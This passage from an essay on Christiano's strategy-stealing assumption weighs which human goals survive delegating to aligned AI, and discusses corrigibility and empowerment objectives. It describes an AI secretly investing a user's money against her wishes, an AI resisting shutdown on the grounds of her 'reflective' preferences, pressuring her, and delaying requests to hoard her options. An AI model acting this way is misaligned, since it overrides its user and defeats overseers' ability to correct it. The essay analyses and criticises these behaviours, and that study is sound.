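Ingrid might prefer to have a court protect what she has rather than defend it herself. Hanson thought a central authority could control settlers at first. While the region around Earth is still growing or inventing quickly, it could send richer and better-equipped forces after anyone who broke the rules. Once that growth slows and the fastest settlers are far away, punishing them becomes too hard, even if everyone at home agrees they should be punished.

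The expansion of the universe eventually makes enforcement from home impossible. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* shows that if settlers spread at an average of 26 percent of the speed of light, those in half the volume they finally occupy can never signal their home galaxy. By the same geometry, the fraction of the volume that can still signal home is 1 / (1 + *v*)³, where *v* is the settlers' speed as a fraction of the speed of light. At 99 percent of the speed of light, about 87 percent of the final volume can never signal home.

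This is a problem for Conrad if he stays at home and hopes to own distant galaxies, because his agents could ignore him and he would never find out. It partly helps Ingrid. Settlers who can't send a signal home can't send a weapon either, so most of the expanders' wealth could never threaten her.

The remaining 13 percent would still amount to hundreds of millions of galaxies. According to Sandberg, clusters of galaxies held together by gravity lose contact with one another only after about 100 billion years. After that, only those within her own cluster could threaten or help her.

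### Too small to bother with

Expanders might also leave Ingrid alone because her valley is worth so little to them. An owner of four billion galaxies gains almost nothing from one more planet, and would give up almost nothing to do its inhabitants a small favour. Even the ruthless settlers in Hanson's first model skip resources that can't support rapid growth. Hanson suggested that a wave of alien settlers might once have passed our solar system and left it untouched for that reason.

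People passed over by the first wave of settlers may still lose what they have to a later one. Hanson acknowledged that slower waves might follow, made up of settlers content with what the first had left behind. A second wave moving at less than 79 percent of the first's speed would reach less than half the volume, but a valley near the starting point would be well within its range.

Ingrid's home is also most tempting to expanders at the beginning, before they have anything else. In Hanson's model, if the risk of losing a seed is constant per mile, settlers at the front launch only after growth at their current oasis starts to slow. So they would use up the fastest-growing resources at home before leaving.

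Sandberg found a similar reason to gather nearby material first. In his example, a rich group's probe, sent directly, reaches a target 200 light years away after 240 years. A poorer group with slower probes would need 361 years. But if it first spends several years gathering material from nearby, it can build faster probes and arrive after 214 years. The rich group could have done the same, so both have a reason to strip their own neighbourhood first.

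The expanders' indifference is therefore least reliable while they are still poor and nearby, and most reliable once they own billions of galaxies. It doesn't protect her from a locust, which will take even a small gain. A locust would leave the valley alone only if seizing it took more resources than it yielded. Even if others spared her neighbour's home, the neighbour would get little comfort, because she wanted to stop them from settling everything else.

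### A home that cannot move

Christiano lists human fragility among the ways his assumption could fail, and Carlsmith likewise thought that good values might be at a disadvantage if they require protecting frail biological people. Having a fixed home creates the same weakness, even when every AI is aligned and a person is behind every threat.

Suppose Conrad has a thousand sites and Ingrid has one valley. If each threatens to destroy one of the other's places, he risks a thousandth of what he has and she risks everything. He might be able to make her give up her vote, her savings or her defences without attacking, and each concession would make his next demand harder to refuse.

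Conrad can also hide or move. Hanson noted that moving unpredictably makes it easier to evade weapons fired from far away. But a valley stays in place on a planet whose orbit an enemy can calculate centuries in advance. Ingrid could move her people, but this would save the community only if its members cared more about each other than about the place.

But machines are vulnerable too. An AI needs chips, electricity, cooling and factories that make spare parts, and a large data centre is easier to find than most villages. A colony in space would depend on mines, power lines and launchers, and Hanson thought long-distance weapons might destroy it even if they couldn't capture it. As long as Conrad's wealth is in a few buildings on Earth, he may have as much to fear from a war as Ingrid does.

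But he can rebuild a data centre and keep copies of his AI elsewhere. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that a gram of diamond, with two types of carbon atom serving as bits, could hold roughly all the world's data and digital copies of everyone in Britain. People who would accept such a copy as themselves could also protect their lives by keeping copies elsewhere.

Ingrid could also store a perfect record of her valley, but she would not regard the record as the valley. Her bargaining position is therefore strongest before Conrad has spread out, while both still have something vital to lose on Earth.

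## Which goals cannot be served by gathering influence first and delegating later?

Ingrid cannot move her valley, but an AI could guard it well enough to give her what she wants. Samuel wants to raise his own children and govern his own town, and no AI can do either for him, however rich or powerful it becomes.

Conrad has the same plan for every purpose. His AI gathers influence, he later decides what the influence is for, and the AI then uses it for that. When Wei Dai pressed Christiano on what a user would ask of an AI that copies its rivals, Christiano gave a very similar instruction: "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". This plan suits a philanthropist who wants to see a disease cured, but not a patient who will die of it next year or a scientist who wants to find the cure herself.

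### Four conditions

Nobody has proved a theorem about which goals the plan can serve. But Christiano's list of ways that copying can fail, the discussion below it and some older philosophy together suggest four conditions:

1. The good will still be available when the waiting ends.
2. The person doesn't mind how the AI gains the influence.
3. The person doesn't mind who brings the good about.
4. The person's values survive the wait.

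The philanthropist meets all the conditions if she wants the disease gone eventually, would take money from any source, doesn't care whose laboratory succeeds, and will still want the cure in thirty years. The patient cannot wait and the scientist cares whose laboratory succeeds, so neither of them meets all the conditions.

In a comment on Christiano's post, Wei Dai warned that keeping one's share of influence may not be enough, for example because time may be of the essence. He seems to have meant "logical" time, roughly the order in which agents reason about one another, but ordinary time is enough to defeat a plan to gather influence first and delegate later.

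### Scruples about means

Flexible influence is useful because a dollar buys the same things wherever it came from, but many people care about the source. Christiano's assumption leaves out some preferences, including scruples about how to acquire resources. Carlsmith described two ways such preferences can put someone at a disadvantage. A paperclip maximiser may be willing to lie, cheat and steal when a good agent is not. The most competitive strategy may also involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny, which doesn't matter to the paperclip maximiser but is a loss to anyone who cares about the victims.

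Suppose Miriam's faith forbids her to lend at interest, and this limits her AI to a return of 3 percent a year while Conrad's earns 5 percent. If they start with equal wealth, her share of their combined total falls to about 13 percent in a century. Her AI can look for the best investments the rule allows, but it can't close the rest of the gap without breaking the rule. She can still follow Conrad's plan of gathering influence first and delegating later, but more slowly. Someone who thinks it wrong to hold great power over others, however they got it, can't follow that plan at all.

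A critic might tell Miriam to bend the rule for thirty years and then use the profits to free a thousand families from debt. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, Williams (1973) discussed a chemist, George, who faces a similar argument. George opposes chemical and biological weapons, but a laboratory that works on them offers him a job. If he refuses, a rival will take the job and push the research in more dangerous directions. Judged by outcomes alone, George should accept. Williams thought this was the wrong answer, because George's opposition to such weapons may be part of what his life is about, and he can't treat it as just one satisfaction to weigh against others.

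Williams was less sure about Jim, a traveller who can save nineteen prisoners by shooting one himself. If Jim refuses, a soldier named Pedro will shoot all twenty. Williams supposed that the utilitarian was probably right about this case, though not for the utilitarian's reasons. So a person can have good reason to break a personal rule when enough is at stake. Miriam might break hers and lend at interest to prevent a famine next month, but building a larger fortune with no settled purpose is a much weaker reason to do so.

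### Whether the wish outlasts the wait

In *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, Christiano imagined two people, Alice and Bob, who compete now and plan to work out what they want once the competition is over. But years of competing would change them. He hoped that aligned AIs could compete in their place, so that Alice and Bob could think in peace and later tell their AIs how to use what they had won.

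A change of mind need not be a failure. Christiano wanted people to have the time and safety to change in ways they choose. If Nadia reflects for ten years and decides that travel bores her, she can still use her savings for something else. The plan fails if waiting wears away a wish she would have wanted to keep, or if somebody manipulates her out of it. Christiano had no clean answer to manipulation, because people need to talk to one another to think well, but they can also use those conversations to mislead. Alice and Bob could avoid this by thinking separately for a long time, but then they couldn't learn from each other.

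A commenter on the essay had the opposite worry, that people may reason well only because competition forces them to. On this view, the European Enlightenment's habits of thought spread largely because their adherents conquered others, or because societies adopted them to avoid conquest. Christiano shared some of this concern. A community that reasons badly would normally lose resources to others. If AIs protected its share regardless of what it believed, it could keep making the same mistakes and eventually use vast resources on something that nobody would like on better reflection.

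Gathering influence first is easier for an AI that already knows its goal. A paperclip maximiser could store its goal in a file and pursue influence for a million years. Christiano noted that people are both the source and the object of the values their AIs serve. Samuel's AI has to learn from Samuel how to use the influence, and Samuel's own life is a large part of what the influence is for. If he changes for the worse while he waits, the AI can no longer rely on him to learn what to do, and it fails at part of its task.

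### Why it might matter who acts

Samuel's AI might tell better bedtime stories than he does, but he may still want to tell them himself. The distinction between agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons helps explain why. PhilPapers' *Agent Relative Value* loosely defines an agent-relative reason as one that makes essential reference to the person who has it, while an agent-neutral reason applies to anyone. Anyone has a reason to tell a story that would make a child happy, but Samuel has an agent-relative reason to tell one that would make his own daughter happy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, Thomas Nagel drew a version of this distinction in 1970, and Derek Parfit introduced the present terms in 1984.

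However, someone can have an agent-relative reason without having a reason to act in person. Suppose Samuel wants his children to be safe. His wish is agent-relative because he gives his own children more weight than other people's, but his AI can still fulfil it by keeping them safe. If he wants to be the one who keeps them safe, the AI can only help him do it. Non-delegable values are therefore a small part of agent-relative values.

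Nozick (1974) argued in *The Experience Machine* that people want to act and not only to enjoy the results. He imagined a person floating in a tank while electrodes give her any experience she likes, such as writing a great novel, and she believes it is really happening. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in for life, partly because they want to do certain things and not just experience doing them.

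An aligned AI is less like this tank than like Nozick's "result machine". That machine produces in the real world whatever result its user would have produced, and adds whatever the user would have contributed to any joint activity. If Samuel's AI ran the town exactly as he would have run it, the roads and schools would be real and nobody would be deceived. But what disturbed Nozick most about all these machines was "their living of our lives for us". In 1989 he added that people want to change reality themselves, and want their free choices to be actual and not merely apparent.

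Bramble (2016), in a survey also called *The Experience Machine*, collected the main replies. People may refuse the tank because they prefer whatever they are used to. When philosophers suppose instead that we are already in the tank, many people don't want to leave. Roger Crisp suggested that early humans who felt that accomplishment mattered in itself became better hunters and won more food and status, so we may have inherited the feeling whether or not it is correct. Bramble asked these critics how such a desire leads people to think that contact with reality is good for everyone, and which of our intuitions about well-being they would still trust.

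Most of this dispute is about whether hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad, is true, but Samuel's case doesn't depend on that. Even if evolution explains why he wants to govern in person, an AI that governs for him leaves that wish unfulfilled. The replies matter more if he would drop the wish after thinking about its origins. He could try the reversal on himself by asking whether he would want the council back if an AI had governed his town well for fifty years. If not, he may only be attached to the arrangement he knows.

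Williams gave a more exact reason why no result can replace an act. He argued that an act can be part of the outcome of someone else's act, but is never part of its own outcome. If Jim refuses to shoot, the outcome includes Pedro killing twenty people. If Samuel hands the town to his AI, the outcome, however good, includes the AI governing the town but not Samuel governing it.

The strength of a commitment doesn't determine whether someone else can carry it out. Williams listed a person, a cause, an institution, a career, one's own genius and the pursuit of danger as things people commit themselves to. A campaigner against chemical weapons may be delighted if an AI gets them abolished without her involvement, and she may be as committed to her cause as a climber is to the mountain. But an AI can't have her career for her, or face danger for the climber in a way the climber would accept.

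Achievement is an especially clear case. Bradford (2012), in *The Value of Achievements*, argued that the value of a product, such as a work of art or a cure for cancer, cannot account for the whole value of achieving it. She attributed that value to difficulty, because overcoming difficulty exercises the will, which she counted as a characteristic human capacity. Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, described an achievement as a difficult and competent process that culminates in a product.

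*The Intrinsic Value of Achievements* (2017) summarizes a theory in which an achievement requires competence, so winning the lottery doesn't count. Buying a ticket led to a prize that was exceptionally hard to win, but the winner got it by luck. Someone who tells an AI to cure cancer is in a similar position. His instruction leads to a cure that is hard to find, but most of the skill is the AI's. He might earn more of the credit if he spent years directing the research.

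Bradford's theory doesn't cover everything that people want to do themselves. Sitting beside a dying father takes no special skill, and there is still a point in a son doing it even if he finds it easy.

### Labour, values and the thing valued

Carlsmith's distinction between labour, the values that direct it and the thing valued helps to show where delegation fails. In his example of parents who hire a security guard, the three are separate, so the parents can replace the guard with a better one, or with an AI, and lose nothing they care about.

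The split matters to Carlsmith because he expects human labour to become wildly uncompetitive in almost every kind of work. Human values could still compete if AIs worked to promote them. The parents would be no worse off than company owners who have never worked in their own factory.

Suppose a child has a fever and her father wants to sit up with her, though a nurse would notice sooner if she got worse. If he cares only about her recovery, he should let the nurse take over. But if he also wants to be the one who is there, replacing him takes away part of what he values. Values are non-delegable when, as here, they depend partly on who does the work.

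With self-government, the split fails at a different point. Samuel doesn't mind who mends the roads or adds up the budget, but he values the townspeople directing the work by their own judgement. He could hand over nearly all the town's labour and keep everything he cares about, as long as the people still made the decisions. An AI that correctly predicted every decision and acted on it before the townspeople met would take away the self-government he values.

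### Four wishes under the plan

The table applies the four conditions to a few ordinary wishes.

| Wish | Will it still be available? | Do the means matter? | Could someone else do it? | Would the wish survive a long wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time with an ageing parent | Not for long | Hardly | No | Perhaps not |
| Care for a particular forest | Only while it stands | Yes, if the money comes from felling trees | Yes, unless she wants to tend it herself | Probably, but her heirs may differ |
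| A religious duty | Today's prayers, no; help for the poor, partly | Often | Prayer, no; help for the poor, perhaps | Doubtful without practice |
| Self-government | Only if the town keeps its independence | Yes, if it gains power by buying votes | The deciding, no | Doubtful without practice |

Suppose Nadia's mother is eighty and has a 92 percent chance of surviving each coming year. If Nadia spends ten years getting rich before she starts to visit, her mother has about a 43 percent chance of still being alive. A return of 50 percent a year would multiply Nadia's money by 58 in that time, but it wouldn't improve her mother's chances unless some of the money paid for medicine that arrived soon enough. A robot could keep her mother from being lonely in the meantime, but if Nadia wants the company as much as her mother does, the robot would not satisfy Nadia's wish.

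How much of the forest above Ingrid's valley is lost while she saves to buy it depends on how fast her money grows relative to the price. Suppose the owner will sell only the whole hillside, at a fixed price of $1 million, and meanwhile clears 3 percent of the remaining trees each year. Ingrid has $500,000. At a return of 5 percent, her money doubles in about 14 years, and by then 35 percent of the forest has gone. At 50 percent it doubles in under two years, and she saves about 95 percent of the trees. Faster growth helps her as long as the price stays the same. If everyone else's savings also grow by 50 percent a year, the price may rise with them, and the forest will keep shrinking while she still can't afford it, despite her AI's excellent returns.

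If Ingrid only wants the forest to thrive, she can let an AI do everything from fighting fires to negotiating with the owner, but she needs to be able to judge the deals it makes. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist, compared our future to that of monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a city, where humans make all the important decisions. Some of the monkeys have loyal human representatives, but even a loyal representative could trade part of the forest for shares in a city bank, and the monkeys would have no idea whether it was a good deal.

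Some parts of a religious duty can be postponed and delegated, while others cannot. Miriam has to pray each morning, and her AI cannot say this morning's prayer for her, nor can she say it herself thirty years from now when she is richer. If she also has a duty to see that the poor have enough to eat, an AI could feed far more of them later than she can today, though this would not help those who are hungry now. But if her faith requires her to give in person, or from what she has honestly earned, the AI's larger donation would not fulfil the duty. Her belief may also depend on her practice, so if she put off praying until her fortune was large enough, she might no longer see any reason to start.

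Samuel's town could let an AI govern for thirty years and then take the power back, but it could not recover the thirty years of self-government it missed. Christiano wanted the AI to keep its user in control of whatever the AI gains. An owner can control a company without ever visiting it, but townspeople who never use their control are not governing themselves in Samuel's sense. After thirty years, few of them would know how to run a meeting or read a budget, and many might prefer not to learn.

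### Delegate the gathering, keep the rest

Samuel has a good answer to most of this. He can have his AI invest as hard as Conrad's does, live on a small part of the proceeds, and raise his children himself, since only the parenting requires his presence. Christiano's *Decoupling deliberation from competition* makes the similar point that once AIs do the competing, a person can contribute so little that it no longer matters whether he takes part.

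A protected remainder of this kind is cheap, and automation may make it cheaper. A parent who leaves a job that pays $60,000 a year to stay home for five years gives up $300,000 in wages. If machines did all paid work, he would have no wages to give up. He would still need something to live on, but higher returns would let him set aside less for it, as with Nadia's fixed budget for travel and dinners. The rest of his money could grow as fast as Conrad's.

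The same answer works for Nadia, who can visit her mother this weekend while her AI invests. It also works for a climber, because a drone landing on the summit doesn't make the mountain any easier to climb. Bradford's theory supports her, since it places value in the difficulty as well as in reaching the top. Miriam can keep her faith alive by praying every morning. None of them has to wait or delegate the act that matters. Miriam's scruple about interest still slows her AI down, but it would do so under any plan.

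Christiano expected many people to keep living in familiar ways while AIs competed elsewhere. He called the community of people who took things slowly the main thread of the human story, and he expected them to decide eventually how the accumulated influence would be used.

### When the act is what competition rewards

The protected remainder works for Samuel as a father because nobody gains from being a better parent to his children than he is. Even if he tells them dull stories, he doesn't lose them to Conrad. Other people want to perform acts that competition does reward, and they can't delegate the gathering of influence while keeping those acts for themselves.

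A carpenter who wants to support his family by his own work cannot do so by letting his AI's investments pay the bills, because then the AI supports his family and his chairs are a hobby. He wants his work to be worth what people pay for it, and that depends on how much the same chair would cost if a machine made it. Some customers may prefer a human maker. But Carlsmith was impatient with the idea that everyone will want human priests and poets, because it assumes that humans will still have the power to pay them. He argued that biological labour could remain important to the economy in the long run only under massive constraints on competition, and he doubted that this was the right path.

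A citizen who thinks that people should defend their country in person faces the same difficulty. She can march in parades and train at weekends. But if the other side sends machines that aim better and need no rest, her country has to let machines fight for it or lose. The parades can still be protected, but they don't defend the country.

Rules can keep machines out of a competition. People still play in chess tournaments, although computers play much better, because the tournaments admit only humans. Such a rule works if every competitor accepts it or somebody can enforce it, but neither is likely in a war.

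Governing combines these problems because a government earns, bargains and sometimes fights, all by making decisions. A council that insists on making those decisions itself must rely on its own judgement and speed to compete.

### A council that decides everything itself

Suppose Samuel's town and the town across the river each have a $100 million fund and an equally capable aligned AI. Each town faces about 1,000 decisions worth making a month, such as contracts, land purchases and loans to new firms. The town across the river lets its AI make them all, reinvests the gains and earns 10 percent a year.

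Samuel's council has time to consider only 20 decisions a month. Its AI picks the 20 most valuable and explains them clearly, and the council lets the other 980 opportunities lapse. If the top 20 bring half the total gain, the town earns 5 percent a year, even if the council never makes a mistake. The two towns start with equal funds, but after 15 years Samuel's has only a third of the combined total.

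The council could keep the 20 large decisions and delegate the 980 small ones. Its return then depends on how often it overrules its AI. If it does so on five of the 20 each month, and each time loses the money that decision would have brought in, the return is 8.75 percent.

| How Samuel's council works | Yearly return | Its share of the two funds after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Decides everything and lets 980 chances lapse | 5% | 9% |
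| Delegates 980, decides 20, overrules the AI on five | 8.75% | 36% |
| Delegates 980, decides 20, always agrees with the AI | 10% | 50% |

The council avoids falling behind only if its decisions don't affect what happens. This result is uncomfortable for people who value deciding because it lets them shape their town.

It leaves out some good reasons to overrule an AI. If the AI recommends selling the playing field and the council keeps it for the children, the town has given up money for something it wants, just as Nadia does when she buys dinner. An aligned AI would probably have known about the children, but it can misread a town, and then the town gains more than it loses when the council corrects it. The loss is harder to justify when the council and the AI want the same thing and the council is worse at getting it. Samuel would accept some of that loss because he thinks a town should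 make its own mistakes.

Faster AIs make Samuel's position worse. If they find so many new opportunities that the other town earns 50 percent a year, while the 20 decisions the council has time for still bring 5 percent, Samuel's town has under 3 percent of the combined funds after ten years. The higher return widens the gap because the council can't hold more meetings when there is more to decide. It wouldn't widen the gap between two people who differed only in their discount rates. A rival can also exploit the council's timetable. If the council meets on Tuesdays, the other town's AI can make an offer on Wednesday that expires the following Monday.

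The council might adopt general rules and let its AI apply them thousands of times a month. This would avoid most of the delay, and a town that only wants to choose its own aims would lose little. Townspeople who want to work through particular questions together would lose more, because the AI would settle nearly all of those questions.

The two towns could instead agree that only councils may decide. Duvenaud wondered whether local governments could end an arms race among themselves if each had its own AI diplomat. He thought the more sophisticated diplomats might race to commit first, and the less sophisticated ones might refuse a complicated deal in case it eventually left them powerless. The two towns' diplomats are equally capable, but Samuel's has to wait for a council meeting before answering an offer.

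Waiting also weakens the town's bargaining position. Christiano pointed out that two people who don't yet know which of them will become stronger both have a reason to promise each other respect. If they talk slowly while their AIs compete at full speed, one may be far ahead before they have agreed on anything. After fifty years, the other town has ten times as much money as Samuel's and much less need of a promise. It could buy up the land around his town, or fund the campaigns of candidates who favour a merger and so determine who sits on the council, even if the council still decides every question itself.

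## Should an assistant gather influence for someone who has not asked for it?

Nadia asks her AI to book a restaurant for Friday and a flight for the spring. She has never mentioned Conrad, but the AI can calculate that if she keeps spending 4 percent of her wealth a year while he spends 1 percent, her share of their combined wealth will fall from half to about 18 percent in fifty years. The AI could book a cheaper flight and invest the difference, and she might never notice. Whether it should do this depends on what it means to do what a user wants, which Wei Dai and Christiano debated in the comments on the strategy-stealing post.

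### Can an AI stay correctable and still keep up?

Their disagreement was about corrigible AI, meaning AI that people can correct. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute originally defined it as AI that lets its programmers change it or switch it off, and preferably helps them do so. Under their definition, it also does not deceive or manipulate its programmers, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and makes sure that people can correct any new systems it builds. Christiano used the word more broadly, to include keeping the user informed and in control.

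Dai thought that corrigible AI would tend to lose. People make mistakes that an ideal strategist would not. An AI that respects those mistakes will do worse than one that works out people's real goals and plans for them with superhuman skill, especially if rivals exploit the mistakes. His example was a game of chess against a superhuman AI. The human player may know that her opponent is getting the better positions but can do nothing about it unless she hands every move to an AI that plays to win.

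Christiano replied that Dai was interpreting "short-term preference" too narrowly. He meant something closer to telling an AI to make money and keep the user in control of any company it starts and of the profits, not an order such as "Start a car company, I hear those are profitable." He thought it better still to tell the AI to acquire flexible influence that the user could use to get what she wants. An AI with that general instruction can plan as far ahead as any rival.

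Dai suspected that Christiano was now using "short-term" differently. Christiano's earlier essays had described an AI that learns, for example, that its user wants an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. Such an AI seems safe because it never attempts anything large, but it won't build a fortune. An AI told to acquire flexible influence might build one, but it is less obviously safe. Dai accused Christiano of equivocating, though probably not on purpose, because Christiano seemed to rely on narrow wishes when arguing that his AI was safe and on broad ones when arguing that it could compete.

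Part of this was a misunderstanding. Christiano explained that the AIs with narrow wishes were a step in training, not the finished product, and he apologised for using "narrow" to mean "short-term" in an older essay. He also said he meant the wishes a user would have on reflection. A user often can't tell whether she is still in control of a complicated situation, so her wish to stay in control must mean control as she would judge it if she understood what was happening. Similarly, she may want her AI to gather resources whose use she cannot yet see.

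This makes the AI more competitive but harder to correct. Dai pointed out that the AI might decide that its user would, on reflection, want it to keep running, and then resist when she tries to turn it off. Christiano agreed that satisfying people's reflective wishes differs from being corrigible. He thought it might be wise to enforce corrigibility in every case as a safeguard, even where people would not choose it on reflection.

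### Six ways for a wish to be short

Issa Rice, who comments as riceissa, listed six senses of "short" and "long" to clear up this confusion. The last column of the table shows which of them Christiano said he meant by "short-term preferences on reflection".

| What varies | Short | Long | Meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Cares about the near future | Cares about the distant future | Short |
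| What the AI optimises | The value of its next action, as the user would estimate it | An open-ended goal for the future | Short |
| Reflection | The user as she is now | The user after much more thought | Long |
| Depth of search | The AI misses consequences that take insight to see | The AI finds them | Neither; this is only the AI's skill |
| How the AI holds the goal | "Whatever Nadia wants" | The particular things Nadia wants | Neither; a separate question |
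| Who can check the plan | The user understands the reasons herself | She can evaluate them only by a procedure that uses other AIs | Neither |

An AI that pursues whatever Nadia wants will stop booking flights once travel bores her, but an AI whose goal is travel itself might carry on booking them.

Christiano had already told Dai that if an AI is well calibrated and understands people well enough to follow a discussion like theirs, it should be right on average when it decides not to be corrigible. This confused Rice, because people's reflective and current selves will disagree about many things, so an AI that follows the reflective self is likely to make the current one unhappy. Christiano replied that "actual preferences" might be a better name for what he meant, and that he would prefer an AI that satisfied his actual preferences to any other kind. But he acknowledged that no process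 of reflection is certain to reveal them. For example, his reflective self might turn out to be selfish and have values opposed to his present ones.

Abram Demski questioned the short horizon. On reflection, people like the taste of junk food but avoid it because of its later effects. An AI that served only their short-term preferences on reflection would ignore those effects and bring them junk food. Extending the horizon from ten minutes to a hundred years would only postpone the problem, because the AI would still ignore any concern about what happens after that.

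Christiano said that by short-term preferences he had meant preferences about what happens soon, based partly on the later consequences. He usually had in mind control, knowledge and resources. He did not often think about "terminal preferences over the near future", meaning wishes for near-term things for their own sake.

Nadia has exactly the kind of preferences he had left out. Control, knowledge and resources are useful for getting something else later, but she wants Friday's dinner for itself. If her AI assumes that every user really wants flexible influence, it will treat her like Conrad.

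### Three people under three readings

The table shows how an AI might act for each person if it follows orders as given, gathers influence by default, or does what it predicts the person would want after long thought.

| Reading | Nadia | Ingrid | Samuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the order as given | Books the restaurant and the flight | Objects to the one new house she complained about | Prepares the papers for Tuesday's council |
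| Gather influence now, ask later | Books a cheaper flight and invests the difference | Builds a large portfolio | Makes all 1,000 of the town's monthly decisions |
| Do what the person would want after long thought | Spends or saves, depending on its prediction | Buys the reservoir above the valley | Governs as it predicts the council would have |

An assistant that only follows orders never overrides anyone, but it can fail all three by their own standards. Ingrid may lose her valley because she complained about a house and never thought about the reservoir. Dai raised this problem by asking what happens if a user doesn't realise that something is valuable, such as a strategic location, a reputation, or a technology that takes years to develop. Ingrid's case is fairly easy, because buying the reservoir serves a wish she already has. Her AI can explain the danger, and she will probably agree.

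An assistant that gathers influence by default overrides Nadia's wishes. It also fails Christiano's own standard, under which a good strategy pursues resources the user considers valuable "without costs that the user would consider serious", because Nadia considers giving up her trips a serious sacrifice. An AI that met this standard would let her spend, and Conrad would gain influence relative to her even though the AI had made no mistake. Ingrid might not mind owning a portfolio, but her neighbour, who objects to expansion anywhere, would mind if it included companies that build on untouched land.

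Rice noted that "reflection" can mean that the person does the thinking or that the AI predicts where it would lead. If Nadia only wants the right holiday, a good prediction may be all she needs. A prediction would not be enough for Samuel, who wants the townspeople to do the thinking, so an assistant that acts on one serves him worst.

An AI can avoid much of this by asking first. Christiano suggested that a natural way to get what a user wants is to reach a good position in the world and ask her later. He preferred this to having the AI estimate her values and optimise for them. But for Nadia, "later" may be after the years she wanted to enjoy. If the AI asks now, leaving the money uninvested for a week while she thinks costs only about 0.8 percent of the sum, even at a return of 50 percent a year. In a fast negotiation the delay might lose her far more, but decisions about how much to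 save are rarely urgent.

The AI should also avoid pressuring her when it asks. Mentioning Conrad every time she ordered dinner would wear her down, which is close to the manipulation that the original definition of corrigibility rules out. One clear explanation, repeated if her circumstances change, would give her the choice. If she understands that her share will shrink and still prefers the trips, an AI that saves for her in secret is replacing her values with Conrad's.

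A stronger warning makes sense when Nadia is about to hand power to someone else. Christiano worried more about people giving their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time than about people dropping out of the competition. When everyone has aligned AI, Nadia could make a similar mistake by giving Conrad permanent control of her votes in exchange for a discount. She might well regret that by her own short-term standards if he used the votes to close her favourite restaurants.

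### Does the AI serve every goal equally well?

An AI can also favour patient goals without anyone intending it, because it is better at serving them. Hubinger (2020), in *operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing*, imagined an AI that tries to do whatever Sundar, the head of Google, tells it, but is much better at making money for Google than at putting the world in a generally good position. Sundar might give it a lot of power to make money without realising that his other values will lose out in the long run. Or he might realise this and have to do it anyway, because competitors use similar systems.

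The AI in this example tries to do what its user wants, so it is aligned in a simple sense. Hubinger therefore treated compatibility with strategy-stealing as a largely separate requirement, which people could check by comparing how well an AI serves different values. Samuel could have Sundar's problem even if his AI has no design flaw, because an AI can do much more for his bank balance than for his wish to raise his children himself. If other towns put their AIs in charge, he may also feel forced to give his AI more power than he wants.

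Hubinger (2019), in *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification*, had already proposed a way to measure this kind of bias. The measure is the standard deviation, across a range of goals, of how much the AI's activity raises or lowers what each goal could achieve. It is zero when the AI helps every goal equally. Hubinger adapted it from a penalty for side effects, which averages the size of the changes and ignores their direction. Hubinger kept the plus and minus signs because the average size is the same whether an AI raises every goal by 10 points or raises half of them by 10 and lowers the other half by 10. The average is 10 in both cases, but the standard deviation is 0 in the first and 10 in the second.

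The test covers impatient goals only if the tester lists them. A tester who listed only the amounts of paperclips, happy people and unspoiled forest in the year 3000 would learn nothing about how the AI treats Nadia.

Even with Nadia's goal on the list, the result depends on how the tester scores each goal. Suppose an AI improves Nadia's holidays by a fifth and also adds a fifth to the wealth Conrad will have in fifty years. If the tester scores each goal by its own standard, the AI is perfectly neutral, yet Nadia's share of wealth keeps falling. If the tester scores everyone by the influence they will hold in fifty years, the AI fails because it let Nadia spend. It could pass by saving her money against her wishes. The first method is the fairer test of whether an assistant serves its user, but it doesn't measure whether the user's values will keep their influence.

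Samuel's goals create a different problem. Say the AI can raise Nadia's and Conrad's scores by 30 points each, but Samuel's by only 3 because he wants to do most things himself. The standard deviation of these gains is about 12.7, and the AI could bring it down to zero only by helping the other two less. A tester could instead divide each gain by the most that any AI could achieve for that goal. All three would then score 1, and the AI would count as neutral. That seems right for judging the AI, but it hides that goals like Samuel's gain less from AI than other people's do.

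### Assistants that do not guess what people want

Some researchers would avoid the argument about what a user really wants by having the AI increase her ability to achieve whatever goals she has. Heitzig and Potham (2025) designed an objective for such an AI in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. The AI estimates how well each person could achieve each of many possible goals, allowing for human error and for what other people are likely to do. It never forms beliefs about which goals people actually have.

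Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derived a revised version from a list of axioms. A person's power, in bits, is

log₂ Σ *C*ᵍ²,

where the sum runs over all possible goals *g*. *C*ᵍ is 1 if she has already reached the goal. Otherwise it is her chance of reaching it, reduced for each step she has to wait. The square, their suggested exponent, favours reliable options. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has 0 bits, because four times one quarter is 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0.

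The robot then combines everyone's power over time, giving extra weight to people who have little. In the 2025 paper, the weights are set so that no gain to one person can justify taking away another person's last choice between two options, if the person gaining already has at least that much choice. The 2026 version lets designers strengthen this protection, for example so that even gains to seven such people couldn't justify the loss. An AI that served both Conrad and Ingrid under this rule would give almost no weight to making him still more powerful, and a lot to her last few choices. But an AI that served only Conrad, and did what he asked, would have no reason to follow the rule.

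Heitzig and Potham tested their 2025 objective in a small simulated grid, where a locked door separated a human from the green square the human wanted to reach. The robot was not told this goal and treated every open cell as a possible one. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. The result is encouraging, but the experiment had only one human and one robot, and they wanted tests with real people in larger settings.

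The robot's behaviour suits someone who wants to walk to the square on her own, but it would suit her less well if she had wanted to find the key herself. A goal in this framework is a set of states of the world, so it could include Samuel's wish only if the robot's model recorded both who governed the town and how well.

### How such an assistant could hoard Nadia's options

An AI that maximises people's power has a reason to stop them from using it up. Suppose Nadia has saved enough for one trip and could go to any of eight places. If these trips are her only possible goals, and she will have no other choices once she has spent the money, she has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power before the trip and 0 afterwards.

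The assistant could not keep her at 3 bits by refusing forever, because then she could not reach any of the eight places. Heitzig and Potham expected their robot to obey eventually for this reason. But it can promise to book the trip in a later year. If Nadia's discount rate is 4 percent and the trip is *j* years away, her power is

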